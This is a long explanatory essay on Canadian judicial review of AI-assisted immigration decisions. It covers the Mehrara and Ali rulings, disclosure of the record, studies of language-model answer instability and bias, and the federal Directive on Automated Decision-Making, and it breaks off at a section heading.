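*Fair Process*, a master's thesis by the immigration lawyer Will Tao (2025), sets out the short timetable for challenging an immigration decision. Applicants have 15 days to go to the Federal Court if the decision was made in Canada, or 60 days if it was made abroad. They then receive the officer's reasons, which don't normally mention triage or any other role for software, and have 30 days to file their full argument. A judge decides whether to grant leave and doesn't explain a refusal.

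The court orders the department to send the certified record only after it grants leave. The record contains the decision, the reasons and "all relevant documents" in the department's possession or control. The applicant therefore has to persuade a judge that her case deserves a hearing before she has seen most of the evidence.

In other federal cases, Rule 317 of the Federal Courts Rules lets a party request relevant material from the agency. The Federal Court of Appeal ties this rule to the principle that judges review a decision on the record the tribunal had. If the agency objects, a judge rules on the objection by looking at the errors alleged in the notice of application, the document that starts the case. In 2025 Canadian National Railway asked the Federal Court to enforce such a request after the government objected that some of the material was irrelevant. The government had to produce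 material on how it made its rules about train crews' working hours. The railway could name the rules it was asking about, which helped its case.

The rule against new evidence, which hurt the ostrich farm, has exceptions for evidence that gives general background, proves a procedural defect, or shows that the official had no evidence for a finding. Judges presume that the official considered everything in the file, since she would otherwise have to discuss every document in her reasons. The applicant must show that the official overlooked something, which is easier if the evidence was important and the reasons don't mention it.

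Two other features of Canadian law keep material out of court. Deliberative secrecy protects an official's internal deliberations unless there is reason to think they were unlawful. Tao, citing Daly, notes that agencies also have no "duty of candour", which would require them to volunteer relevant information to the court.

### Mehrara v. Canada

Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian who had studied chemical engineering, ran a production business until the pandemic halted it. Royal Roads University accepted her for a master's degree in global management, and she explained in her study plan how the degree would help her set up a new workshop. She planned to bring her son, while her husband would stay in Iran.

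An officer refused the study permit and the son's visa, reasoning that bringing the child weakened Mehrara's ties to Iran. The officer also couldn't see why someone with a business to run would choose to study. The file notes contained the line "File processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) describes how officers used two of Chinook's modules. Module 3 displayed details such as age and marital status in columns, and officers could open the original documents at the same time. Module 4 offered ready-made reasons for refusal that officers could adapt.

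Mehrara argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion and that the record was incomplete without the material Chinook had produced. She also asked the Court to stop presuming, in every Chinook case, that the officer had considered all the evidence. Her expert, Tao, submitted an affidavit of 1,105 pages, including exhibits, which the government wanted struck out. Justice Michael Battista admitted it as background on the technology but gave no weight to the parts that were legal argument.

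Battista found the fettering argument speculative. The officer had not produced the training manuals, and her affidavit resembled another officer's, but neither showed that she hadn't made her own decision. Mehrara's estimate of how little time the officer had spent on the file rested on untested assumptions. Battista also kept the presumption, because an applicant can rebut it by comparing the reasons with her evidence, without the official's entire file.

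On the record, Mehrara should have filed a motion for production. She hadn't because IRCC deletes the Chinook material every day, so there was nothing left to produce. Battista decided the point anyway, as if she had filed one, and found that the record didn't need any of the three things she wanted:

- Working notes are temporary reminders that an officer makes while handling a file, and a Chinook manual compares them to a "post-it note". Battista thought an officer's passing thoughts were marginally relevant at most, and that review would become unworkable if courts had to examine them.
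- Risk indicators, Chinook's warning keywords, played no part. Mehrara's file recorded "N/A", and the officer testified that she didn't know what the indicators were.
- The spreadsheets gathered information that was already in IRCC's main database, apart from the working notes. Battista found no evidence that they generated statistics of their own.

Mehrara still won, because the officer's reasons didn't fit her evidence. The officer hadn't explained why taking one close relative abroad and leaving another at home would make her less likely to return. Battista quoted an earlier ruling that, by this reasoning, officers would in effect refuse everyone who travels with a family member. The officer had also doubted the logic of the study plan without answering Mehrara's detailed account of it. Battista sent both applications to a different officer.

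He ended by warning that the record might be incomplete in another case, particularly one with risk indicators. He wrote that "systematic daily deletion" of everything the technology generates "may not reflect best practice". He added that the principle that officials must justify their use of power would be "hollow" without a basic understanding of how they use it.

The ruling makes sense for a case the applicant could win from the reasons alone. But the officer's testimony is weaker evidence than Battista suggests. If an officer doesn't know what a risk indicator is, she probably didn't knowingly rely on one, but she is also a poor witness on what her software does. Battista's answer on the presumption also works less well for generated reasons, because a language model can easily mention every important document in a file the officer never opened.

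In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Administrative Law Matters), Daly reads *Mehrara* as entitling an applicant to know "not much at all" about the use of AI in her case. The government doesn't have to provide details unless something on the face of the reasons shows that an official used the technology in a way that casts doubt on the decision. He concludes that judicial review is not the best place to learn how government uses technology, and that sceptics should put their effort into access-to-information requests and changes to the law. Tao finds, however, that access requests often produce late and heavily redacted documents.

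### The circular problem

An applicant can get documents only if they are relevant to an error she has alleged. If she alleges that a model influenced the officer but has no evidence of it, the judge will call her argument speculative, and the evidence is in the documents she can't get. Mehrara's original application alleged that the refusal was unreasonable and that she had received no reasons. Her lawyers developed the arguments about Chinook later, but Battista still treated the mismatch between evidence and reasons as the essence of the case.

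A careful lawyer would now allege a software error from the start. But alleging an error early doesn't prove it, and Karas and Asadi stress that the applicant must connect the tool to a concrete error. Falco (2025), in *Decisions made by AI*, notes that demands for the information given to AI software have so far failed in court, though he expects one to succeed eventually.

Access is harder still when a vendor runs the model on its own servers. The immigration rule covers documents in the department's "possession or control", but the department may hold only a score, and its control over the rest probably depends on the contract. Tao considers it an open question whether a model's rules or audit trail count as relevant documents, even if the department has them.

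Deletion helps the department as long as the applicant has the burden of proof, but Battista suggested a way to limit this advantage. If a motion for production turns up nothing, he said, the judge at the main hearing should consider the missing information under the principles of justification, accountability and transparency. He quoted another judge's warning that withholding what an official relied on raises "the spectre of immunization of decision-making". A judge could therefore refuse to presume that an officer considered everything if the department had deleted the summary she worked from. No Canadian court appears to have done this in a case involving an AI system.

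An applicant who alleges bias or an unfair process may also be able to ask for more documents. In *Blair*, a man requested complete copies of documents in the record and, on those grounds, other documents that the decision-maker had never seen. The Federal Court (2026) partly allowed his motion.

### Where courts have required disclosure

Less than three months before *Mehrara*, Battista had ruled for Abdiqani Ibrahim Ali, a refugee who wanted to know how the government had found evidence against him. Ali had received protection in 2017 as a Somali threatened by the armed group Al Shabaab. The border agency later produced photographs of a Kenyan student and claimed he was Ali. Ali asked how the agency had found and matched the pictures. The government's lawyer answered that the agency had used a "manual process" and no facial recognition software, and an investigator later offered similar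 evidence. The tribunal accepted the lawyer's assurance, held that the method was irrelevant, and revoked Ali's refugee status.

In *Ali v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024), Justice Battista of the Federal Court found this unfair. Ali was entitled to know the source of the photographs and the method of comparison so that he could test their reliability. An unsworn assurance from the opposing lawyer was not enough when Ali could lose his status and face removal from Canada. The tribunal had also ignored his evidence that the student had a scar above one eyebrow and he didn't.

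In *Barre* (2022), the applicants alleged that the border agency had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition product, to match their photographs. According to the headnote in the Federal Courts Reports, the tribunal was wrong to let the government withhold its method under the *Privacy Act*. The Court found it "curious" to cite a law protecting personal information when the government had disclosed only the personal information of two Kenyan students.

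The Supreme Court of Canada required disclosure of a scoring method as early as 2005. In *May v. Ferndale Institution*, prisoners serving life sentences were moved out of minimum security after a computerized scale rated them medium-security. Harper Grey explains that they won because the Correctional Service hadn't disclosed the scoring matrix, the table that converts facts about a prisoner into points. According to a Supreme Court summary, the prisoners had argued that they couldn't challenge the scale's usefulness without the matrix. The Court declared the transfers void, with three judges dissenting. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Policy bulletin 451* records that in a later case, *Khela*, another prisoner had not received the matrix either.

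All these people had more at stake than a visa applicant usually does, and the law gave them stronger rights. Tao points out that the prison cases rested on statutory duties and were not ordinary judicial review. He also questions how sharply courts should distinguish between refugees and visa applicants, since some people need a visa to reach Canada and claim protection. A visa applicant might build on *Ali* if the department used a model's output as evidence against her, because a flag for suspected fraud is closer to Ali's photographs than to a spreadsheet column showing her age.

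### Tao's argument

Tao argues that the department's systems have changed how it makes decisions, and that courts review both fairness and reasonableness badly because they can't see the change. An applicant can't answer a warning she doesn't know about, so the process may be unfair. A judge who examines only the reasons may find them adequate, or may mistake stock wording for an officer's lapse when the department had chosen to process a whole group of applications the same way. Tao therefore thinks the court in *Haghshenas* was wrong to worry about elevating process over substance, since the process partly determines the substance.

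One of his examples is overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training data so closely that it predicts new cases less well. Another government agency raised this concern when it reviewed IRCC's triage model for visitors extending their stay. An overfitted model could put an applicant in the wrong group without the officer's reasons showing the error. Judges would need the data and some technical help to find the fault.

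Tao doubts that courts will do much of this work. Most immigration applicants don't get leave, or their cases end without a ruling, often because the government offers to reopen the file. An applicant who accepts gets another chance at a visa, but her search for the documents ends. Tao recommends writing procedural protections into the immigration statute and adding a code of procedure, with the aim of "getting it right the first time".

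Tao represents immigrants and was Mehrara's expert, so he isn't a neutral observer. He also suspects that automation is the reason for the Federal Court's growing immigration caseload, but he doesn't establish this. More applications or more refusals could have the same effect. His remedy suits the problem, because it would put the duty to disclose on the department before anyone sues. But he leaves much of the code's content open, and Parliament would have to act.

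### Officers' notes

Applicants now get one useful document, the officer's decision notes, sooner. IRCC has sent these notes with refusals of most temporary residence applications since 29 July 2025, and of most permanent residence applications since 26 May 2026. It doesn't automatically send them with refusals of electronic travel authorizations, temporary resident permits or humanitarian applications like Mavis Baker's.

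The department may remove sensitive passages, so it advises people who go to court to say they have not received reasons, even if they have the note. The Court can then request the complete reasons and check whether anything is missing.

IRCC describes the notes as an explanation of the refusal from the officer who made the final decision, but doesn't promise that they will mention software. Some may contain a line like the one in Mehrara's file, but an applicant can learn from it only that the officer used Chinook, not what Chinook displayed. According to IRCC's 2024 briefing on the tool, any indicators on an application appear in the notes in IRCC's main database. An applicant might still not see them if they are outside the final officer's note or the department removes them. The officer also doesn't have to mention triage.

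The officer could add a sentence or two to the notes stating which systems had produced a score, warning, summary or draft for the file, and whether she had seen that output. The applicant would then know what to ask for before her deadline passed.

### What the record would need

For a refusal that involved a predictive model, a court would need:

- the facts about the applicant that the model used, so that she can spot a mistake such as "no prior travel" when her passport shows two trips;
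- the score, flag or category as the officer saw it, with any cut-off;
- the model's version, what its designers trained it to predict, and on what data;
- test results for that version, including how often its flags are right and how it performs on people like her;
- a note of when the officer saw the result and whether it changed her view.

For a language model, the list is different because the wording of the request can shape the answer:

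- the model's name, version and settings;
- the full prompt, including standing instructions that the department wrote and the officer may never have seen;
- the documents the model received, so that the applicant can check whether her letters were among them;
- the unedited output, including any drafts the officer rejected;
- the officer's changes, and a log showing which original documents she opened.

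The department has to save the output because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It also needs continued access to the same version of the model, or nobody can rerun the applicant's file with a different nationality. Vendors withdraw old models, so the contract should keep that version available at least until any court case is over.

*Mehrara* gives some support for asking for this material, even though the applicant lost on the record. Battista relied on the fact that Chinook, in its current form, doesn't add outside information or rework and characterise the evidence. A risk score does add outside information, because it draws on what other people did, and a generated summary reworks the evidence.

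The government would probably answer that prompts and rejected drafts are like working notes, and so part of the officer's private thinking. That argument is more convincing for a prompt the officer typed than for a draft the model produced. But the prompt may also be the most revealing document. If the officer typed "write a refusal based on weak family ties" before opening the file, she had decided before looking at the evidence, and that should be enough to overcome deliberative secrecy.

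### Trade secrets, security and cost

Canadian courts already handle confidential business information in judicial review, so a vendor's objection that disclosure would reveal its trade secrets would not be new to them. In a dispute over bids for airport security contracts, the Federal Court (2026) noted that the parties had reached an agreement partly because the record would contain sensitive commercial information. They still argued about redactions, and according to Canadian Lawyer, the combined record was about 13,000 pages. Unlike a company, a student refused a permit probably can't afford a lawyer to read that much. But she rarely needs a vendor's source code. The facts the model used about her, its output and its error rates would usually help her more, and most of that information reveals little to a competitor. Tools that the department built itself, such as Chinook, have no vendor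 whose secrets need protecting.

Security is a better objection to disclosure. If IRCC published its investigative keywords, applicants who knew which employer's name triggered a check would use another. That justifies keeping the list from the public, but not from a judge. The immigration statute lets the government ask the Court to keep material from the applicant, and the Attorney General of Canada's *AGC Appeal Factum s.38* (2024) argues that even a classified record can go to the judge hearing a judicial review. The applicant still can't respond to material she hasn't seen. Tao describes *Li*, a case in which the Chief Justice found the redacted material irrelevant and the applicant didn't contest it. Often the department could disclose the result of a check, such as a bank's reply that an account doesn't exist, without revealing the keyword that prompted it.

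Keeping records for millions of applications would cost something, but a prompt and a page of output take up very little storage. Most of the expense would come from staff reviewing documents before release, which they would need to do only for refusals that reach court. IRCC could publish a model's test results once and refer to them in every file. IRCC also defends Chinook's lack of storage as a privacy measure, because it avoids creating another database of personal information. But IRCC could save the material in its main database, which already holds the applicant's file, and delete the material once the deadline for going to court has passed.

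## Can the test catch errors repeated across thousands of files?

Even a complete record of one refusal shows only one output from a system that a department uses on thousands of people. A judge reviewing that refusal asks whether it was justified and rarely sees how the system treated anyone else. She can therefore fail to notice if the system gives different answers to the same file or makes the same mistake about everyone from a particular country.

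### One file, 100 runs

Suppose a department runs a student's study permit application through a language model 100 times without changing a word. The model refuses it 62 times and approves it 38 times. The reasons given for refusal are that her savings cover only the first year and that the program overlaps with her earlier degree. The reasons given for approval are that her parents have promised to pay for the second year and that some overlap is normal in a master's program. Each decision discusses the evidence and reaches a conclusion that follows from it.

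The student receives one of the 62 refusals. A judge could uphold it, because more than one outcome can be reasonable. But the law allows a range of outcomes because the legislature gave someone a choice, and that doesn't justify an agency leaving the choice to chance. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes an American judge, James Shull, who was removed from the bench by the Virginia Supreme Court after he settled a child custody case by tossing a coin. Unlike the families in Shull's court, the student has a cogent explanation, but she can't learn from it why she was refused, because the same model would have produced an equally cogent explanation for an approval in 38 runs out of 100. If two students submitted identical files, they would get different answers 47 per cent of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38).

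Human officers disagree too, as government lawyers would point out, and applicants have always depended on which officer opens the file. Nobody has shown that a model is less consistent than a visa office. But a department can measure a model's inconsistency in an afternoon and act on the result. If it ran the student's file 101 times and followed the majority, it would refuse her about 99 per cent of the time. That would be consistent, but it would also mean refusing nearly every student in her position even though the model's results are closely divided. It would be better to have an officer decide when the results are split.

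### How often do language models change their answers?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built 500 questions from US appeal cases in which the judges had split two to one. They asked three models each question 20 times, with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A question counted as unstable even if only one run in 20 differed, so many of the splits were more lopsided than the student's. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

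Case difficulty explains only part of this instability, because just 24 questions made all three models unstable. The researchers suspect technical causes, such as servers adding up long series of rounded numbers in different orders.

Some newer models also give inconsistent results. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), researchers had three models re-mark 15 items from Thai bar exam essays three times each, again at temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.6 was practically consistent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro were not. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that when one model identified the legal issues in 50 judgments twice, the two runs had an agreement score of 78.3 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent for two human experts. An officer who relies on a generated summary could therefore see different issues depending on the run.

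Models do much better where the law is clear. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models on immigration rules such as a minimum income for sponsors and a one-year deadline for asylum claims. Adding emotional stories to the files changed outcomes by only 0.8 per cent overall, and not at all for six of the models. In *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 followed the law every time. Inconsistent decisions are therefore mostly a problem where the law leaves a real choice, which is also where judges defer most.

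A consistent model can still be wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an eligibility case that depended on nested exceptions. Two Claude models wrongly found the person ineligible in all three runs, GPT-5-mini was right in one of three runs, and GPT-5.4 was right every time. Repeating the question would not have exposed the Claude models' mistake.

People with the same facts also don't submit identical files. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, told language models to rewrite 1,000 US consumer complaints in 36 styles and keep every fact. The styles varied with the imagined writer's age, education, social class and location. Three systems then decided whether each complainant should get money. Two versions of the same complaint got different answers between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. For 22.9 per cent of complaints, GPT-5-mini didn't give all 36 versions the same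 answer. Some rewrites had altered a fact, but the instability remained when Priest excluded the ones that checkers had flagged.

The quality of the argument can matter even more. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 20 model configurations as judges in 15 appeal cases that had divided real courts. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments. The stronger advocates typically won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, even though sides were assigned at random. Some of this effect is desirable, because a decision-maker should respond to good arguments. But a visa applicant might lose because she can't afford a lawyer, and the refusal would read as if her case had been weak.

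Predictive models can be arbitrary in a different way. Many models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The department's chosen model may reject an applicant every time, while another that performed just as well in testing would have approved her. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research generally hadn't tested whether these differences remain when a human makes the final decision.

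### What Vavilov says about consistency

The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Vavilov* that people can generally expect agencies to treat like cases alike, and that results should not depend merely on who decides. But it also said that agencies are not bound by their earlier decisions the way courts are bound by precedent, and it repeated an older remark that "a lack of unanimity is the price to pay" for decision-makers' freedom and independence.

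That reasoning doesn't apply well to the student's 100 runs. The law tolerates disagreement between officers because it wants each to exercise independent judgment. When one model gives two answers because of rounding on a server, the public gets inconsistent decisions without the benefit of independent judgment.

*Vavilov* also requires an agency to explain any departure from a longstanding practice or an established line of its own decisions, or the new decision will be unreasonable. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* cites the Federal Court of Appeal's ruling in *Toth v. Canada* on the importance of consistency. This rule would help an applicant if a model approved 95% of files like hers but refused hers without explaining the difference. It helps the student much less, because a 62–38 split is too even to count as a practice.

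The rule could also apply when a vendor updates its software. *Confidently Wrong* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7 to 98.5 per cent between March and April, though the model name stayed the same. An update could also make a department stricter about family ties without anyone there deciding on it. If the department had routinely approved a certain kind of applicant for years, it would have to justify the change with more than the vendor's update, which has nothing to do with the applicants.

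In both situations, the applicant has to know about the other files. Visa officers' decisions are not published, so a lawyer normally knows only about her own clients' files. Rerunning the file would produce evidence that the system gives different results for the same application, but that evidence would come after the decision, so a court could admit it only under an exception to the rule against new evidence. Evidence that the outcome depended on chance might qualify under the exception for proof of a procedural defect.

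The Court declined to make judges settle persistent legal disagreements among an agency's members under correctness review. A judge can mention the disagreement in her reasons and encourage the agency to resolve it. If it continues, the agency may find it increasingly hard to justify decisions that merely prolong it. The Court recommended training materials, checklists and templates to improve consistency, provided they don't fetter decision-makers. An AI model could also be used for this purpose under the same condition.

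### Errors that show only in the totals

Systematic bias can be harder to prove than inconsistency. Suppose officers using a model refuse 400 of 1,000 applicants from one country, and 300 of 1,000 applicants with equivalent files from elsewhere. If the country explains the difference, about 100 of the 400 were refused because of it, but nobody can tell which 100. Each of the 400 has a one-in-four chance of being among them, and in a civil case a fact has to be more likely than not. All 400 could therefore fail to prove that bias changed their result, including the 100 for whom it did.

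A lawyer probably couldn't detect the pattern from her own practice either. In 50 files from each group, she might find 20 refusals in one and 15 in the other. Even if the system treated both groups identically, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in three. The department, unlike her, has enough files to compare 1,000 from each group. At the same refusal rates, the gap would be 100 refusals, which would almost never happen by chance.

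Bias and inconsistency are separate faults, as *LLMs on Trial* (2025) stresses in its method for testing models on criminal sentencing. In Priest's results, the gaps between groups in who got money were all under half a percentage point because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 per cent and its social class gap by 87 per cent, but did not make its decisions on individual complaints detectably more stable. The same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another model. A department that reports only group averages could therefore truthfully say it had nearly removed a bias even though its decisions on individual applicants were as inconsistent as before.

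Canadian law does not always require proof that bias changed the result. An applicant can win by showing that a reasonable, informed person would doubt the decision-maker's impartiality, as Mavis Baker did. In *A Reasonable Apprehension of AI Bias*, Scassa (2024), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, explores what that idea can teach about software. She distinguishes a reasonable apprehension of bias from harmful bias, meaning repeated errors that produce unfair outcomes, and from discrimination on the grounds listed in human rights statutes. A system that treated rural residents worse than city residents could be harmful without counting as discrimination under most of those statutes. A rural applicant who was refused might still argue that the decision was unreasonable if where she lived was irrelevant to the legal test.

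Scassa's main example is *R. v. R.D.S.*, which began when police in Halifax charged a Black 15-year-old with assaulting a white officer. Judge Sparks, who was also Black, acquitted him and remarked that police officers "do overreact, particularly when they're dealing with nonwhite groups". Two higher courts in the province found a reasonable apprehension of bias. In 1997 the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Cory, in the majority, thought nobody could have attacked the acquittal if Judge Sparks had stopped after assessing the witnesses.

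Scassa infers from the case of Judge Sparks, who got into trouble for revealing her thinking, that a right to an explanation may not expose much bias. Software doesn't make such remarks. Its assumptions are in choices that people made earlier, such as what data to collect and how to label it, which an explanation of one output will usually leave out. She also doubts that cleaner data or a human reviewer will be enough. Those who propose a "human in the loop" seldom say who this person should be, what experience they should have, or whether an employer will treat frequent disagreement with the system as a fault.

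Scassa suggests that a reasonable apprehension of bias might arise when a person regularly accepts a system's recommendations without thinking. This argument is promising for applicants, because they could prove the habit with a department's own statistics and would not have to show that it changed a particular result. But it appears untested in court. Scassa also warns against reducing bias to a check of the system's outputs, which is sensible advice for designers, but applicants may have no other proof.

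### Could a court review the system itself?

An applicant might do better to challenge the design directly, as people challenge regulations. Roland Auer challenged the federal Child Support Guidelines, regulations that the cabinet made under the *Divorce Act*. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, he argued that they made a paying parent bear a greater share of a child's costs than the other parent. *Auer v. Auer* (2024) confirmed that judges review regulations for reasonableness. Challengers who say that a regulation doesn't serve its statute's purpose no longer have to show that it is "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to that purpose.

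Auer still lost because Parliament had given the cabinet very broad authority, as one of his lawyers explains in *2024 developments in administrative law relevant to energy law and regulation*. The cabinet could lawfully choose a formula that ignored the other parent's income and risked counting some expenses twice. Challengers must also overcome a presumption that regulations are valid, and judges won't consider whether a regulation is wise or will work. They consider its consequences only to decide whether the statute reasonably authorised rules with those consequences.

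That last point could help someone challenging a model. Evidence that it refuses far more people from one country would be relevant to whether Parliament had authorised a system with that effect, but not to whether the policy was bad. Auer put extensive expert evidence about the guidelines' effects before the courts, but the Supreme Court didn't need to decide whether judges may use such evidence.

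Under an old rule, a by-law or regulation also can't treat groups differently unless the statute allows it. In *Arcade Amusements*, the Supreme Court struck down a Montreal by-law that kept people under 18 out of amusement arcades, because nothing in the city's powers authorised distinctions by age. A much earlier case applied the rule to a village that required muzzles or chains only for dogs over thirty-five pounds. If the cabinet put the invented visa model's country penalty into a regulation, a lawyer could ask which section of the statute permitted it, and there might be a good answer. But as long as the penalty is only a number in a model, nobody has enacted it, and the question may never come up.

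The main obstacle is therefore that a model isn't a regulation. It more closely resembles guidance, the policies and handbooks that agencies write for their staff. In *Judicial Review of Rulemaking*, completed before *Auer*, Sarro (2025) treats it as an open question whether courts should review the substance of guidance. Courts do sometimes review a policy along with a decision that applied it, as the Federal Court of Appeal did with the stamping-out policy in the ostrich case. But that policy was in writing and the agency had a file of evidence supporting it, whereas no comparable text sets out what a neural network's weights require.

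People at the department did make decisions that a court could review. They chose the data, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, and for a language model they wrote the instructions and decided that one run was enough. A judge could ask whether the statute allows those choices without understanding the model's weights. An applicant would need to identify those choices in her application, which again raises the problem of access to documents. If the department has published an impact assessment, it may describe some of them.

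Sarro's main worry about strict review is that regulated industries would raise so many objections that they delay rules that protect the public. That worry has less force here because visa applicants lack the power of a regulated industry. He also thinks judges should give rule-makers room at the start, when nobody can know a rule's effects, and hold them to any promise to check the effects later. This approach suits software well, because a department can reasonably launch a model on limited evidence, but after 100,000 decisions it has the results and can no longer use uncertainty as an excuse.

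### What one win changes

If the student wins in court, the usual remedy is to send her file back to the department. If the department runs it through the same model again, she has a 38 per cent chance of approval. If she can win a second court case after another refusal, her overall chance of approval across the two new runs is about 62 per cent. A student who can pay for two court cases can therefore get two more chances at approval than a student with the same file and no lawyer.

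If an error is systematic, running the same model again on a returned file will probably repeat it. In the earlier example, a fraud model wrongly flagged 300 people from one country. If the department refused them all and one of them won in court, the other 299 refusals would remain in force, and by then many of the deadlines for going to court would have passed. The judge could direct an officer to decide the returned file without the model's output. That would protect that applicant, but the department could keep using the model for everyone else.

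A declaration that the department was using a model unlawfully would affect more than the file under review. The Court granted a declaration in *Ewert*, but only for breach of a specific statutory duty. The government can also avoid a ruling by offering to reopen the file.

### 33,000 cases and 44 judges

The Federal Court received 5,000 to 6,000 immigration cases a year around 2014, and 9,700 in 2021. Its chief justice, Alan Diner, expected about 33,000 in 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Federal Court staff work weekends, on vacation to keep up with cases* (2026). More than 14,000 had arrived by the end of June, so he was expecting the pace to pick up. About 28,000 more were pending, and judges had granted hearings in almost 1,000. The Court has 44 judges, the same number as in 2020.

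There appears to be no current figure for the share of refusals that end up in court. The 33,000 cases include refugee and deportation matters as well as visas. If the department refused a million applications in a year, these cases would amount to at most 3.3 per cent of refusals, and only a small part of them would get a hearing.

The cases that reach court are also a poor sample. They come from people who could find a lawyer and meet a short deadline, and people whom a system wrongly approved never sue. A judge may still notice repetition, as Justice Grammond did in *Safarian* when he recognised stock sentences he had read in many other files. But this depends on identical wording, and a language model can phrase the same bad reason differently in every letter.

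The Court has a way to handle many cases that raise the same question. It received more than 2,000 challenges to Bill C-12, a 2026 law that restricts refugee claims, and its judges plan to decide the central constitutional issue through a small number of them. They could do the same for a faulty model if hundreds of applicants made the same complaint about it. But people refused because of a flaw in a model may not know that it affected others too, whereas everyone affected by Bill C-12 could read the law.

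## Which other legal rules could fill the gaps?

If the law required a department to test a model and publish the results before using it, someone could find a flaw without waiting for a person harmed by it to sue. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a rule of this kind, but it is a policy for public servants, not a statute. Quebec has gone further for some decisions, and European law imposes requirements on automated decisions that the reasonableness test doesn't.

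### The federal Directive

The Directive comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls federal departments' spending and internal management. Mabkhout's French-language reference article *Directive* (2026) traces it to a 2017 paper by Michael Karlin, a public servant. The Directive took effect in 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. The current text dates from 2025.

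Before using an automated system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25 per cent is at Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 per cent at Level II (moderate), up to 75 per cent at Level III (high), and above that at Level IV (very high). Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points has its risk score reduced by 15 per cent.

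Suppose the invented visa model scores 90 points for risk, or 53 per cent. That puts it at Level III. If the department has enough safeguards, the score drops to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the model moves to Level II. The applicants have just as much to lose, but the Directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision.

The weighting of the questions is also odd. Those about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points, or 36 per cent of the total, so even the gravest consequences can't lift a system above Level II on their own. Questions about data are worth almost as much, up to 55 points. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This sensibly denies credit for an unconfirmed safeguard, but it also gives the department a better score for not having found out about a risk.

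The level determines what the department must do. This table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposal that preceded the 2025 revision.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General account of the system online | Also an individual explanation with any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
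| Human involvement | System may decide, staff can override it | Same as Level I | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Mabkhout likewise reports that the 2025 text requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that outside review starts at Level II.

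Under the proposal, an explanation for a refusal would have to include the principal factors behind the system's output, such as the weights in a score, and how officers used that output. This goes beyond *Vavilov*, under which an officer can give adequate reasons without mentioning that a score existed. The visa applicant would learn about the score and could ask about the +0.9 for her country group.

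Whatever the system's level, departments must check its data and model before launch for bias and other factors that could make results unfair, and must monitor the results afterwards. The 2024 proposal would also have departments record complaints and each time staff overrode the system. The override records could supply the missing figures on how often officials reject a system's advice.

The Directive also requires a department that licenses a company's software to keep the right to examine and test it, including for a court case. This right weakens any claim that the department has no control over a model running on someone else's servers, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone saved the prompt or the output.

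### Coverage and compliance

The Directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Directive applies to assisted decisions as well as automated ones, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal. The guide's examples include using machine-defined criteria to sort applications by complexity, and summarising a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility.

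Those examples are hard to reconcile with IRCC's AI strategy, which lists triage and summaries among the "everyday" uses that fall outside the decision-making process. If an officer uses a generated summary to decide whether someone qualifies, the guide calls for an impact assessment, however IRCC classifies the tool.

The Directive doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, national security systems or the provinces. It also doesn't cover systems that a department built or bought before April 2020, unless the department has since modified them significantly. Chinook predates April 2020, so whether the Directive covers it probably depends on how much Chinook 3+ differs from earlier versions. Retraining a model doesn't count as a modification if it doesn't significantly affect how the system works, but a department can find that out only by retesting the model.

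Compliance is hard to measure. By early 2026, departments had published 32 impact assessments, Mabkhout reports, while a federal register listed more than 400 AI systems from 42 institutions. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the register includes systems that departments are only considering or developing, and some that the Directive doesn't cover. But Mabkhout concludes that the Directive has had a fairly limited effect, and suggests that its weak legal status has slowed departments down. In the consultations before the 2025 revision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025) included among its themes monitoring how departments carry out the Directive and exempting fewer departments from it.

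A department that ignores the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* risks little in practice. The Directive's 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to respond with any measure the *Financial Administration Act* permits, and Mabkhout points out that the Board could withhold money. But that would also hurt the people waiting for the department's services. The Directive gives the person who received the decision no remedy.

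### Can an applicant rely on a breach?

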